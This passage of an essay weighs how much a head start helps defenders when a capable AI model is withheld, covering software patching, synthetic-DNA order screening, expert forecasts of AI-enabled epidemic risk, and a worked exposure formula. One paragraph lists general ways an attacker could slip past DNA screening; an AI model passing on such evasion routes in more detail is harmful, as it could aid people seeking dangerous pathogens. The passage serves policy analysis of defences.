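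Defenders can also use the time to do more than fix flaws. At one partner bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Anthropic also recommends safer default settings, detailed logs and multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. These measures work even when defenders don't know which flaw an attacker will use. Multi-factor authentication would have made that reused password much less useful to the ransomware criminals.

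Each side of this argument is probably right about some organisations. A large software company that controls its own code gains a lot from early access, because it can find flaws, fix them and distribute the fixes within weeks. Volunteer developers with a backlog gain less, and the owner of an old airport computer may gain nothing.

### Defences against epidemics

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is one of the main proposed defences against an engineered epidemic. Someone who wants to build a virus needs its genetic material, and most laboratories order DNA from specialised companies. These companies can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is.

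Screening also has gaps. An attacker can look for a company that does not screen, split an order into harmless-looking pieces, or make DNA on their own machine. To close these gaps, many countries would have to agree on rules and enforce them. Detecting outbreaks early requires laboratories that test samples continuously, and vaccines are slow to produce.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with good track records. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether deliberately or by accident.

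The median expert put this at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities that were hypothetical in the study, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. If both figures are right, the new abilities add 1.2 percentage points a year, which is the most that even perfect safeguards on every model could remove. DNA screening might also reduce the original 0.3%, because it affects people who never use AI.

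These are opinions about an event with few precedents, and new evidence has already changed some of them. In mid-2025, the company Active Site ran a randomised trial of how access to language models affects people's skills in a real laboratory. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the generalists predicted its results more accurately than the biosecurity and virology experts. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028, and their answers moved closer together. They also said that the risk would be twice as high if a future trial showed a fivefold gain from models. The models in the 2025 trial are now well over a year old, so the trial is weak evidence about today's strongest models.

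### Comparing the head start with the time to defend

The benefit of a delay depends on two lengths of time. H is the head start, the months between the beginning of defensive work and the day attackers get the capability. D is the number of months the defence takes to complete. Suppose the work proceeds at a steady pace, so that a fraction t/D is done after t months. If H is shorter than D, the exposure that remains after attackers get the capability is

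(D − H)² / (2D)

This counts months of full exposure, so two months with half the defences missing count as one. If H is longer than D, the exposure is zero. If defenders have no head start, it is D/2.

The table applies the formula to two examples from computing and one from biology. The five months in the first two rows is roughly the head start Glasswing's partners had. All the other inputs are assumptions.

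| Example | Head start (H) | Time to defend (D) | Exposure without a head start | Exposure with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A browser that updates itself | 5 months | 4 months | 2 months | None |
| A hospital network with old equipment | 5 months | 30 months | 15 months | 10.4 months |
| DNA screening, disease detection and vaccines | 6 months | 60 months | 30 months | 24.3 months |
| The same, if work starts 30 months earlier | 36 months | 60 months | 30 months | 4.8 months |

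The browser's makers finish in time, but the hospital is still exposed for most of the period. A slightly longer lag would make little difference. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that GLM-5.3 is further behind hosted models than Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview suggests, but a head start of six or seven months would still leave the hospital exposed for about nine months.

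In biology, a six-month head start removes only a fifth of the exposure, but that fifth is 5.7 months, more than the hospital gains and nearly three times what the browser gains. Early in a long project almost no defences are in place, so each month of delay prevents nearly a month of full exposure. Delay is therefore still useful in biology, although the slowness of biological defence is a reason not to rely on delay alone.

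The forecasts give a rough idea of how much a head start would reduce the risk of an epidemic that kills over 100,000 people. An extra risk of 1.2 percentage points a year is 0.1 points a month. Over the whole period, the new abilities would add 3 points without a head start, about 2.4 with a head start of six months and about 0.5 with one of 36 months. The first six months would therefore lower the risk by a little under 0.6 points, or roughly 1 in 175. This assumes that models without safeguards have the abilities the experts were asked about and, generously, that the defences eventually remove all of the added risk.

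Defenders lose all of these gains if they don't start work until attackers have the model. Glasswing's partners started at once because they had thousands of specific flaws to fix. A government that hears about a restricted model with dangerous skills in virology has no similar list of problems to fix, and may find it easier to wait. But it can start without the model. Requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders years before anyone builds such a model could give it a much longer head start than a developer provides by withholding a model for six months.
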